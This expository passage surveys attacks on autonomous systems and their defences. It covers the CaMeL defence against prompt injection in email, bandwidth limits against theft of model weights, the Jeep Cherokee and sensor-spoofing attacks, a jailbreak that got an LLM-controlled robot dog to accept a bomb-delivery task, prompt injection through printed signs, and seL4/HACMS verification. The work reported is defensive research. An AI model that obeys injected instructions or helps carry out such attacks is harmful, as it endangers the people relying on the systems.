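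In the contract example, the hidden instruction could not mark the other email as read, because the program would contain no such step. It might still corrupt the summary, since the second model has to read the malicious text to summarise it. CaMeL therefore guarantees limits on an agent's actions but not the accuracy of its reports. It also has trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", where the plan depends on the untrusted text. It completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Somebody also has to write the rules. CaMeL's approach is fairly close to what managing trust would have to mean for an agent, and it needs no reputation scores.

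Limiting outgoing data sets a minimum time for stealing model weights over a network, regardless of the intruder's skill. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the machines that hold it can send out no more than one megabyte per second in total, copying it takes at least eleven and a half days. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025 as part of the protections for Claude Opus 4. The company's own researchers, who constantly move very large files, have to work within the same limit or ask for exceptions, and a thief could exploit each exception. The limit also doesn't prevent someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

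## How were cars and robots attacked in the mid-2010s, and was the AI the target?

In the 2015 agenda, Russell and colleagues discussed self-driving cars under law and ethics, where they asked who should be liable for accidents, but not under security. By then, researchers had already been taking control of ordinary cars for almost five years.

An attacker can exploit a flaw like Heartbleed in the software of a car or robot, send a message or sensor signal that the machine accepts without checking who sent it, or cause a learned model to misinterpret what a sensor correctly recorded, as adversarial examples do. Only the last of these attacks targets the AI itself, and the best-known attacks on cars were not of that kind.

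### Ways into an ordinary car

Cars in the mid-2010s contained dozens of small computers, which controlled parts such as the brakes, engine and radio. These computers exchanged messages over shared wires called a CAN (controller area network) bus. Each message carried a number identifying its subject, such as the force to apply to the steering, but no proof of which computer had sent it, so any computer on the bus could send messages that appeared to come from another.

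Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego tested the security of an ordinary sedan in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). They plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port under the dashboard and sent the car their own messages. They could stop the engine, disable the brakes or brake a single wheel, whatever the driver did.

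Critics replied that someone who can plug in a laptop can also cut the brake lines. The same two groups accepted the point and spent the next year looking for ways in from outside. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, reported several:

- A music file. It played normally on a PC, but when the car's CD player read it, the player sent the researchers' messages onto the bus.
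- A mechanic's diagnostic tool. Anyone on the workshop's Wi-Fi could infect it. It then infected the cars it was connected to, and it could spread the infection to other tools.
- Bluetooth. An app on the driver's phone could attack the car. Without the phone, an attacker nearby could guess the pairing code, which took about ten hours on average.
- A phone call. The researchers called the car's built-in mobile connection and played a sound recording that contained the exploit. A telephone, an iPod and a pair of earphones were enough.

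Each of these gave complete control of the car, because an attacker could use a computer connected to one bus to reach the others. The flaws were familiar. The Bluetooth software was missing a length check, as in Heartbleed, although here the excess data overwrote memory instead of leaking it.

### The Jeep Cherokee

Neither university paper named the car or gave enough detail for others to repeat the attacks, and manufacturers went on describing their cars as safe from wireless attack. Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, and Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, set out to disprove this with a car straight from the dealer. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, described every step of the attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee:

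1. The Jeep's entertainment unit had a mobile connection through the carrier Sprint. Sprint let any device on its network contact any other, so Valasek in Pittsburgh could reach a Jeep in St. Louis.
2. The unit had left a port open to a service that its own programs used to communicate with one another. The service asked for no password and offered a function that ran any command it received. This was enough to control the radio and the air conditioning, and to track the car.
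3. The unit's main chip could not send messages on the CAN bus, but it could install new software on a second chip that could. The second chip did not check whether the software came from the manufacturer. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks working out how to write a version that would pass on their messages.
4. The entertainment unit was connected to both of the Jeep's internal networks, including the one for the brakes and steering. The computers there had no way to recognise a false message.

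The attackers had only limited control of the Jeep's brakes and steering. To disable the brakes, they used a function that lets a mechanic bleed them, and the Jeep normally accepted such commands only below about 5 to 10 miles per hour. When they tried to steer, their messages conflicted with the parking assistant's, and the Jeep switched the feature off. (A Toyota Prius that Valasek and Miller had tested earlier obeyed whichever message arrived more often.) The attackers could stop the parking assistant's messages by first putting it into diagnostic mode, but that also worked only at low speed.

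Other functions were vulnerable at higher speeds. In July 2015, *Wired* published an account of a test drive in which Valasek and Miller took over a Jeep with a reporter at the wheel. According to the summary in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch.

The attackers got into the Jeep through an open port on its radio. They did not have to fool any of its automatic features, such as the cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, but automation increased the damage they could do. A car that can park itself needs steering that a computer can control, so the attackers could send commands to the steering.

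### The recall

Valasek and Miller also estimated how many vehicles were vulnerable. One scan of Sprint's network found 2,695, of which 21 appeared twice. A smaller population would have produced more repeats. A formula biologists use to estimate animal populations gives 2,694² / 19, or about 382,000 vehicles, plus or minus about 89,000. The true number was probably higher, because cars driven often are more likely to appear twice, which lowers the estimate. The recall covered 1.4 million vehicles.

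The manufacturer already knew about the open port when Valasek and Miller reported it. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, stated in its chronology that an outside test had found the port nine months earlier, in January 2014. The company began closing the port on new cars in July 2014 but did not release the update for 2013 and 2014 models until July 2015. It maintained that the flaw was not legally a defect, but recalled the cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked it to.

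Sprint blocked the port across its network within days of the *Wired* article, which ended the long-range attack without owners having to do anything. Updating the cars took much longer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), the carmaker had fixed 1,134,759 of 1,416,709 vehicles (80%) after a year.

FCA US knew of no case in which anyone had used the flaw outside research. Criminals, however, have exploited the lack of authentication on the CAN bus by connecting to it physically. In 2023 the engineer Ken Tindell explained how thieves had stolen a London security researcher's Toyota RAV4. They pulled out a headlight, connected a device disguised as a portable speaker to the wires behind it, and sent a false message that a valid key was present. This applied Koscher's attack to theft, which also answers the objection about brake lines, since cutting them does not help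 anyone steal a car.

### Blinding and deceiving sensors

An attacker can also leave the computers alone and interfere with what they measure. Lidar and ultrasonic parking sensors both send out a pulse, of light or of sound, and wait for the echo. If the pulse travels at speed *c* and the echo returns after a time *t*, the obstacle is at a distance

*d* = *ct*/2

An attacker who sends a lidar or ultrasonic sensor a pulse like its own at the right moment can make it detect an obstacle that isn't there. For a false wall 50 metres away, the pulse has to reach the lidar a third of a microsecond after the lidar fires. An ultrasonic sensor listens for about 12 milliseconds for obstacles up to two metres away, so the attacker has much more time.

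In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues attacked a commercial lidar and a commercial driver-assistance camera in 2015, using parts that cost less than $60. They made the lidar report several copies of a wall, which its software sometimes classified as a car. They also dazzled the camera with a cheap laser, and it did not recover while the beam was on it.

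These were indoor tests. The closest false object appeared 20 metres away. The lidar's tracking software kept treating the same false wall as a new object, and a more careful system could take that as a warning. On a road, the attacker would also have to keep a beam 1.5 millimetres wide on a moving lens. Petit and colleagues nevertheless expected similar results outdoors.

The following year Yan, Xu and Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, tested attacks on complete cars, including a Tesla Model S. When they played loud ultrasound at its parking sensors, the Tesla failed to detect obstacles and hit them while parking itself or driving to its owner with no one inside. The transmitter had to be within 20 centimetres, or a metre with better equipment. They also jammed the radar, using laboratory equipment worth far more than Petit's. The cart carrying this equipment, which the Tesla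 had displayed as a car ahead, vanished from the display. The cart and the Tesla were stationary, two or three metres apart.

The ultrasonic result was partly due to an ordinary design flaw. When noise drowned out the echoes, the Tesla treated the lack of an echo as a lack of obstacles. A car could instead treat unusual noise as a fault and stop, but then anyone transmitting noise could stop it.

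Encryption does not help much here, because the echo from an obstacle carries no cryptographic signature. Petit and colleagues suggested that a lidar could skip pulses at random and keep listening. If it detects an echo for a skipped pulse, the signal must have come from another source. This test does not work for cameras, which emit no signal, so the researchers recommended using several overlapping cameras and better filters.

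Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and the ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no digital signature. An attacker can transmit slightly stronger copies, wait until the receiver follows them, and then gradually shift their timing. Andrew Kerns, Todd Humphreys and colleagues did this to a small helicopter drone in New Mexico in 2012, from about 600 metres away, and described it in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014). The false signals indicated that the hovering drone was rising, so it descended, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground.

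GPS spoofing is now common outside the laboratory, mostly around war zones. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that it was affecting about 1,500 airline flights a day by August 2024. Europe's Galileo satellites began an authentication service for civilian users in July 2025, but only receivers that support it can use it.

### A surgical robot and a factory arm

Some of the university researchers who had hacked cars moved on to surgical robots. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington attacked the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a distance. While volunteers used it to move small blocks, the researchers intercepted the commands on the network between operator and robot and delayed, dropped or altered them. This made the movements jerky and the task harder. The researchers could also take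 over the robot completely, or trigger its emergency stop repeatedly so that nobody could use it.

The Raven II accepted unencrypted commands without verifying who sent them, so anyone who could connect to it could pose as the surgeon. Bonaci and colleagues found that encrypting the commands would add little overhead. The robot made no decisions of its own beyond safety checks, and the attackers exploited one of those checks, the emergency stop.

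In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Davide Quarta and colleagues in Milan and the security company Trend Micro examined an industrial arm made by ABB. They assumed an attacker on the factory's network, and found memory errors and weak authentication that gave full control of the arm's computer. They could change the settings that keep its movements accurate, so that it produced slightly faulty parts without any visible sign. They could also make the operator's handheld panel show that the robot was in a safe mode when it was not, which could get someone killed. The flaws, which ABB fixed, were again in ordinary software.

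### Stickers on a stop sign

The clearest attack on a learned model used stickers. A faint change to every pixel, which is enough to fool a network with an image file, does not survive on a real object, because printers and cameras lose such fine detail and the object looks different from every distance. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues addressed this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Their program searched for a sticker pattern δ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

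λ‖*M*·δ‖ + average over all photographs *x* of *J*(*f*(*x* + *T*ₓ(*M*·δ)), *y*\*)

*M* limits the pattern to the areas where the stickers go, and *T*ₓ fits it to the sign's position in each photograph. *J* measures how far the network's output *f* is from the output *y*\* that the attacker wants. The first term keeps the stickers small. Averaging over photographs taken from many distances and angles makes the pattern work at all of those distances and angles. The program also favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

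A few black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a sign-recognition network classify it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph. The network made the same error in 84.8% of the frames tested in video from a moving car. But the researchers had trained the network themselves to recognise only 17 kinds of sign, and they gave it images already cropped to the sign.

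Jiajun Lu, David Forsyth and colleagues at the University of Illinois objected in two 2017 papers. They argued that a moving car sees a sign from many distances, and an attack that works at one distance may fail at another. A car also needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene. The two standard detectors they tested still found Eykholt's altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues then designed new stickers to fool one of these detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they reported that the stickers hid a stop sign in 63.5% of the frames of an outdoor video.

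The reply showed that detectors can be fooled too, but not that a car would drive past the sign. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues published *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which reported tests of sign recognition in commercial cars. One attack from earlier research worked every time against one function of one system, but most did much worse than the original papers had suggested. The researchers concluded that this was probably because many commercial systems remember a sign, once they have recognised it, until the car has passed it.

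The stickers have to work in every frame to hide a sign from such a system. If they work in 63.5% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that the system misses the sign ten times in a row is 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%. The real chance is higher because consecutive frames resemble each other, but the 63.5% figure still overstates the danger.

The same memory makes a false sign more effective, because the system only has to accept it once. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a projector on a drone to display false traffic signs to a passing car, and a commercial driver-assistance system accepted them. The system's learned model correctly recognised the pictures as traffic signs, but it had no way to check whether the road authority had put them there.

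Researchers have also misled the learned models in a production car. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, published in 2019, reported attacks on a Tesla's automatic wipers and lane recognition that did not require breaking into the car's computer. On a test course, a few small stickers on the road made Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver could take over at any time.

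Some attacks combine a false signal with a weakness in the model. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that a car's learned detector did not recognise false lidar points sent at random as an obstacle just ahead. When they calculated which points would mislead the detector, they succeeded about 75% of the time against Baidu's Apollo self-driving software. They tested the effect on driving only in simulation.

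| Demonstration | Access needed | Result | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koscher and colleagues | Laptop plugged into the car | Control of brakes and engine | Unauthenticated signal |
| Checkoway and colleagues | CD, workshop tool, Bluetooth or phone call | Complete control of the car | Ordinary software, then unauthenticated signal |
| Valasek and Miller | Any device on the same mobile network | Control of brakes and steering, mostly at low speed | Ordinary software, then unauthenticated signal |
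| Petit and colleagues | Light source aimed at the sensor | Blinded camera, false walls | Unauthenticated signal |
| Yan and colleagues | Transmitter close to the car | Obstacles not detected | Unauthenticated signal |
| Kerns and colleagues | Radio transmitter about 600 metres away | Drone descended | Unauthenticated signal |
| Bonaci and colleagues | Network between surgeon and robot | Control of the robot | Unauthenticated signal |
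| Quarta and colleagues | Factory network | Inaccurate movements, false display | Ordinary software |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on a sign | Stop sign misread | Learned model |

Only the stickers depend on a learned model. The other attacks would have worked just as well on machines without one.

### Robots and rules in 2025 and 2026

The software flaws have persisted in newer machines. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack on robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi by sending them the network's name and password over Bluetooth. The robots all used the same secret key to protect this step, and they inserted the network's name into a command without checking it. An attacker within Bluetooth range could therefore put a command in the name, and the robot would run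 it with full privileges. An infected robot could then attack others nearby. Valasek and Miller had warned of a similar chain reaction among Jeeps.

Cars still have such flaws too. In January 2026, participants at Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking contest in Tokyo, demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws, mainly in entertainment units and chargers.

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, Australia's ABC News reported that October. The company blamed passwords stolen from other services, though researchers had earlier shown it how to bypass the PIN that protected the camera. Neither method involves the robot's navigation or any learned model.

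Robots that take instructions through a language model are different because the AI can be the target. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues acted as the robot's user and used a second language model to rewrite forbidden requests until the robot's model accepted them. They succeeded with every harmful task they tried on three systems, including a Unitree robot dog that accepted a request to deliver a bomb.

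A stranger can attack such a robot with a printed sign. In *CHAI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues carried out prompt injection by placing written instructions in view of a robot's camera. The attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases in a drone tracking task and 81.8% in a driving task, both mostly on simulated or recorded scenes, and it also worked on a small robotic car. It uses ordinary words, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate a pattern of stickers. So far, the known attacks on robots through language models have been research demonstrations rather than crimes.

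Regulators have concentrated on networks and software. In 2016 the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits* described the Jeep research and warned drivers, but placed no duties on manufacturers. In 2020 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 155, which requires a manufacturer to show that it has a system for managing cyber risks over the life of a vehicle, including risks in suppliers' parts, and that it has applied this system to each new model. The manufacturer must also watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authorities at least once a year. The European Union has applied these rules to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU because updating the old electronics would have cost too much.

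The Jeep would have had trouble passing, because the regulation's list of threats includes false messages, tampered updates and the misuse of remote connections, and its countermeasures include checking where a message came from. FCA US would also have found it hard to justify leaving an open port on older cars for eighteen months. The United States has not adopted the regulation, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance for carmakers is voluntary. China's mandatory standard took effect for new models in January 2026.

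Regulation 155 has no separate entry for inputs designed to fool a learned model, although a manufacturer's risk assessment could include them. It does not apply to robot dogs or vacuum cleaners. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers those. It has required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of its other duties begin in December 2027. Both laws require manufacturers to assess risks, test their products and repair flaws, but neither requires proof that the software between the radio and the brakes does only what it should.

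## Can formally verified software protect an autonomous system?

In formal verification, engineers describe mathematically everything a program may do, then prove that its code never does anything else. A computer checks each step of the proof. Engineers can do this at least for small programs. The proof covers every input, not just the ones somebody has tested.

A specification for the heartbeat function behind Heartbleed might require it to return a message of *L* bytes if the stated length *N* equals *L*, and otherwise to return nothing. Anyone trying to prove that the faulty code meets this specification has to show that it gives the right answer for every *L* and *N*. The proof fails because with *L* = 1 and *N* = 64,000, the code returns 63,999 bytes too many. A tester would find the same error only by thinking of sending a false length.

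Russell and colleagues cited the seL4 operating-system kernel and HACMS, a DARPA programme to build secure software for vehicles, as examples of recent progress in verification. HACMS later put seL4 on a helicopter and had professional hackers attack it in flight.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

An operating system's kernel controls the processor and memory, and determines what each program may use. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore controls everything that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, so drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. This keeps it to about 10,000 lines of C, compared with tens of millions for Linux.

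The proof connects two descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification lists what may happen when a program makes a request, without the details of how the kernel carries it out. The C code is what the developers wrote. The central theorem, functional correctness, is that the code has no behaviour outside the specification:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

Researchers can then prove things about the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and most of the results also hold for the code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* dates the completion of this proof to 2009. The proof also rules out many ordinary bugs. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* gives the example of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

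A specification can itself permit something dangerous, so functional correctness alone does not make a kernel secure. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, described the security theorems that followed:

- Authority confinement: no program can ever gain more access than the system's policy gives it.
- Integrity: no program can change data unless the policy permits it.
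- Confidentiality: no program can learn about another program's data or activity without permission.

Proving confidentiality took extra work because it does not automatically carry over from a specification to the code. For example, if a specification lets a request return any number, a program that always returns the secret key meets it, because the key is a number. The researchers had to remove such freedom from the specification before they could prove that the code preserves confidentiality. In 2013 they also extended the proof from the C code to the machine code for one type of Arm processor, so the guarantee no longer depended on the compiler.

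*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 verifying it. Of those 20, eleven went into the proof and nine into improving their tools and methods. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of C. The kernel takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, slightly more than the 206 taken by a similar unverified kernel.

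### A compromised camera

Suppose a drone's computer runs three programs on seL4. The camera program processes pictures. The command program receives radio messages, uses a secret key to check that they come from the operator, and passes on the genuine ones. The motor driver controls the motors.

On seL4, a program can affect anything outside itself only through a capability, which is a record of one object and what the program may do with it. The kernel keeps these records in its own memory, where programs cannot alter them. A program asks the kernel to use, say, its capability number 3, and the kernel looks up number 3 in that program's list. The drone's designers set up the lists as follows:

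| Program | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Camera program | Read the camera; send messages to the command program |
| Command program | Use the radio; receive messages from the camera program; send messages to the motor driver |
| Motor driver | Receive messages from the command program; control the motors |

An attacker now exploits a flaw in the camera program and runs their own code in it. They have four obvious ways to try to reach the motors:

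1. They ask the kernel to send a message to the motor driver. No number in the camera program's list leads there, so the kernel returns an error.
2. They try to write directly into the motor driver's memory. The kernel has set up the processor so that the camera program's addresses lead only to its own memory, and the processor blocks the attempt.
3. They make a long series of unusual requests in the hope of obtaining a new capability. Authority confinement guarantees that no such series exists.
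4. They send the command program a message that looks like an order from the operator. The message arrives, because the camera program may send messages there, but the attacker doesn't have the key, so the command program rejects it.

The command program, not the kernel, stops the fourth attempt. If the command program mishandled messages from the camera, the attacker could take it over as well and use its capability to reach the motors. The designers therefore still have to get the command program and the motor driver right, but the camera program does not have to be secure. In the Jeep, by contrast, any computer on the CAN bus could send messages to the brakes.

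Linux also keeps programs out of one another's memory. But a serious flaw anywhere in its millions of lines of code could let an attacker bypass this protection, and nobody has proved that the code has no such flaws.

### Checking every instruction in hardware

seL4 limits the damage from a compromised camera program but does not prevent the compromise. The SAFE project, which the 2015 agenda gave as its example of low-level protection, was an attempt to stop such attacks at the first wrong instruction.

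In SAFE, every word of memory carries a tag, a label that ordinary programs cannot change. Each time the processor carries out an instruction, a separate unit looks up the tags of the instruction and its data in a table of rules. The matching rule determines whether the instruction is allowed and what tag the result receives. If the table has no matching rule, software works one out and adds it.

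To stop Heartbleed, the system could tag every word of the heartbeat message with the number 17 and the next block of memory with 18. The program's pointer to the message, a number that gives its location in memory, would also carry the tag 17. One rule would allow a read only if the pointer's tag matched the memory's tag, so the processor would stop the program if it tried to read past the end of the message's block. Other rules could mark everything that comes from the network and everything computed from it. A rule against running marked text as a command might have stopped the Bash bug too. CaMeL keeps a similar record of where an AI agent's data came from, but in software.

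SAFE required a new processor, a new instruction set and new programming languages, so existing software could not run on it. DARPA's funding ended in 2015. By then, members of the team had added the tag unit to a conventional processor. The unit typically slowed benchmark programs by less than 10%, but it increased energy use by up to about 60% and more than doubled the chip area needed for memory. Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory, presented a successor called Dover (Draper, 2016), and a company formed in 2017 to sell the technology.

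The same DARPA programme paid for CHERI, a less radical design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. A CHERI pointer contains a location and the limits of the block of memory the program may use. A hidden one-bit tag shows whether the pointer is genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program tampers with the pointer. In the Heartbleed case, the pointer to the message would carry the message's limits, and the processor would block any attempt to read beyond them.

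Most C programs need only small changes to run on CHERI, which is probably why it has outlasted SAFE. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, built a CHERI prototype called Morello and distributed the first boards in 2022. Other companies have since designed small CHERI processors for embedded devices. *CHERI* (Watson and Moore, 2024) acknowledges support from four successive DARPA research programmes.

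Special hardware may become less important if programmers stop making memory errors. Wallach (2026) raised this question in a security conference keynote, where he discussed translating C into Rust, a language that prevents most such errors. Both CHERI and Rust often deal with an error by stopping the program. Wallach noted that a Rust program that stopped this way led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. Stopping a web server is usually better than letting it leak keys, but stopping the program that keeps a helicopter in the air may be no better than letting it be hacked.

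### The HACMS experiment

HACMS tested whether vehicles with formally verified software could withstand skilled attackers. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Under the threat model, attackers had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access. Fisher and colleagues explained that remote attacks matter most because one attacker can use them on many vehicles at once.

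A red team, a group of professional hackers hired to break in, attacked the vehicles before the work began and again as it progressed:

| Stage | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Six weeks, the vehicles, documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Phase 1 | Six weeks, documents and source code | No break-in to the quadcopter |
| Phase 2 | Six weeks, source code and full control of the Linux part | No remote break-in and no escape from the Linux part |
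| Final demonstration | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Some subsystems compromised, but flight remained safe |

Before the rebuild, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also compromised Little Bird in 2013 and, according to Klein and colleagues, could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes another attack on the unprotected quadcopter, in which hackers got in through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it back to their own base.

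In the first phase, researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the software was free of such errors, that it would discard any message that was malformed or did not come from an authenticated sender, and that every valid message that arrived would eventually affect the motors. The guarantee did not cover jamming, which can stop messages from arriving. The new quadcopter could do almost everything the old one could, although about a fifth of its GPS route-following was missing.

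In the second phase, the researchers deliberately made the quadcopter less secure by adding a camera program that ran on ordinary Linux, since few manufacturers can replace all their old software. They used seL4 to isolate Linux from the critical programs. The red team received full control of the Linux part, as if they had already hacked it. When they attacked from Linux during flight, they destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

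Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on Little Bird. They first ran the existing software unchanged in a single virtual machine on seL4, which added no security. They then split it across several virtual machines connected by narrow channels. Next they rewrote the parts that communicate with the ground as small programs running directly on seL4, and left the camera and Wi-Fi software on Linux. Finally, they worked out what an attacker who controlled each part could still do. For example, an attacker who controlled the camera software could send false data to the program that manages the flight, so that program had to check the data.

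In February 2017 Little Bird flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked it from the camera and from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The safety pilot did not touch the controls. DARPA recounts that two test pilots were on board, which shows how confident the team was by then.

These reports come from people with a stake in the outcome, since Fisher, Launchbury and Richards all managed the programme and Klein's group built seL4. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had practically no security, so authentication and a safer programming language would have stopped many attacks without any proofs, and nobody rebuilt another quadcopter with equal care but no proofs for comparison. The second-phase test is more informative, because the attackers started with everything except a way through the isolation. Even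 so, six weeks without an escape would not mean much against a state that can work for years. The evidence that the isolation would withstand attacks the red team did not try comes from the proof.

DARPA has since tried to spread the methods. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports plans to test them on a much larger military drone. It also reports that Amazon Web Services relies on formal methods every day to secure data and identify users.

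### When the assumptions are false

The agenda's warning about assumptions follows from the general form of a verification theorem, which Russell and colleagues gave as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". If φ is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees anything. Little Bird, for instance, had a verified geofence, a program that keeps it inside a permitted area. A geofence that relies on GPS assumes that the GPS position is right, so an attacker who sends false GPS signals can lead the aircraft out of the area without invalidating any proof.

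Experience supports the warning, but it also shows that a proof can be very effective where its assumptions hold. Fisher and colleagues described a 2011 project in which John Regehr and others tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. All of the CompCert bugs were in an unverified part or in the model of the hardware. They found none in the verified part in six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the equivalent part.

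seL4 has a similar record. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the 10,000 verified lines since 2009. It has found defects in versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, such as the one for several processor cores, and small ones in every kind of unverified code that the verified versions depend on.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proof. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware has to work as described, and devices that write directly to memory must not misbehave. This last assumption matters in the drone, because a camera may deliver its pictures in exactly that way. A malicious camera could then overwrite the kernel, unless the designers use hardware that limits where it can write.

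Processor side channels are a harder problem. A side channel reveals information through a physical effect of a computation, such as the time it takes. In January 2018, eleven months after Little Bird's flight, researchers published Spectre, an attack that affected most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it before the prediction can be checked. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but some traces remain.

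One form of Spectre gets around a length check like the one that was missing in Heartbleed:

1. The attacker sends valid lengths many times, so the processor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker sends a false length. While the processor is still carrying out the check, it guesses that the check will succeed and reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the message.
3. Still guessing, it uses the byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next. If the byte is 83, it copies the contents of place 83 into its cache, a small, fast memory.
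4. The check fails and the processor discards the byte, but place 83 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. Place 83 is the fastest, so the secret byte is 83.

The code contained the check, and the program never returned the secret. A proof that the code meets its specification would be correct, because the specification does not cover the cache.

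The seL4 confidentiality theorem covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, and the project states that the model omits some, including timing channels. The integrity theorem doesn't assume that the model includes every channel, so a side channel does not let one program alter another's data.

For a drone, however, a leak can be enough to lose control. Suppose the attacker in the camera program uses timing to learn the command program's secret key and sends it out over Wi-Fi. An accomplice can then transmit orders with that key, and the command program will pass them to the motors. The camera program never changed anything it shouldn't have, so the integrity theorem still held. No one has reported such an attack on a HACMS vehicle, but the proof didn't cover timing attacks. Designers could keep the key on a separate chip, or clear the cache whenever the processor switches between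 programs, which would slow the system somewhat.

### What the kernel cannot prove about a learned model

Even with perfect hardware, a verified kernel does not make a learned model accurate. If a car running seL4 comes to the stop sign with stickers on it, the kernel guarantees that no other program alters the camera's image on its way to the sign-recognition network, or the network's output on its way to the brakes, but the network still misreads the sign as "speed limit 45".

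Engineers can't simply extend the proof to the network, because they would need a specification, in terms of pixel values, of which pictures show a stop sign. Nobody can write one, which is why engineers trained a network instead. Randomized smoothing can guarantee that small changes to a picture won't change the network's answer, but it can't guarantee that the answer is right.

Russell and colleagues mentioned another kind of guarantee, from statistics. Suppose a network classifies all of its *n* training pictures correctly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, it will misjudge at most a fraction ε of new pictures, provided that

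*n* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where *H* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2³²˙⁰⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln *H* is about 22 million. For an error rate of at most 1%, this formula requires about 2.2 billion labelled pictures. Tighter formulas exist, but they share a more basic limitation. The new pictures have to come at random from the same source as the training pictures, and an attacker with stickers does not choose pictures at random.

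A more practical approach is to leave the learned model unverified and add a small verified program that can override it. The geofence, for example, overrides the rest of the software if the helicopter is about to leave its area, whatever the reason. Engineers can specify it because "stay inside this area" is easy to express in coordinates. They could verify a speed limiter for a car in the same way, but not a program that makes the car stop at every stop sign, because that program would first have to recognise the signs.

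Isolation protected the HACMS vehicles partly because they could fly without their cameras. A self-driving car, however, depends on its cameras and other sensors for nearly every decision. If an attacker took over its vision software, the verified software could at best bring the car to a controlled stop.

### Proofs written by AI

Verification took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, so it was practical only for a few critical programs. Language models have changed this quickly. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from Galois, the company that created Ivory, describes a coding agent that could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to direct it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected models to make verification much cheaper. He pointed out that their mistakes matter less here than in most tasks, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step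 and the model can try again.

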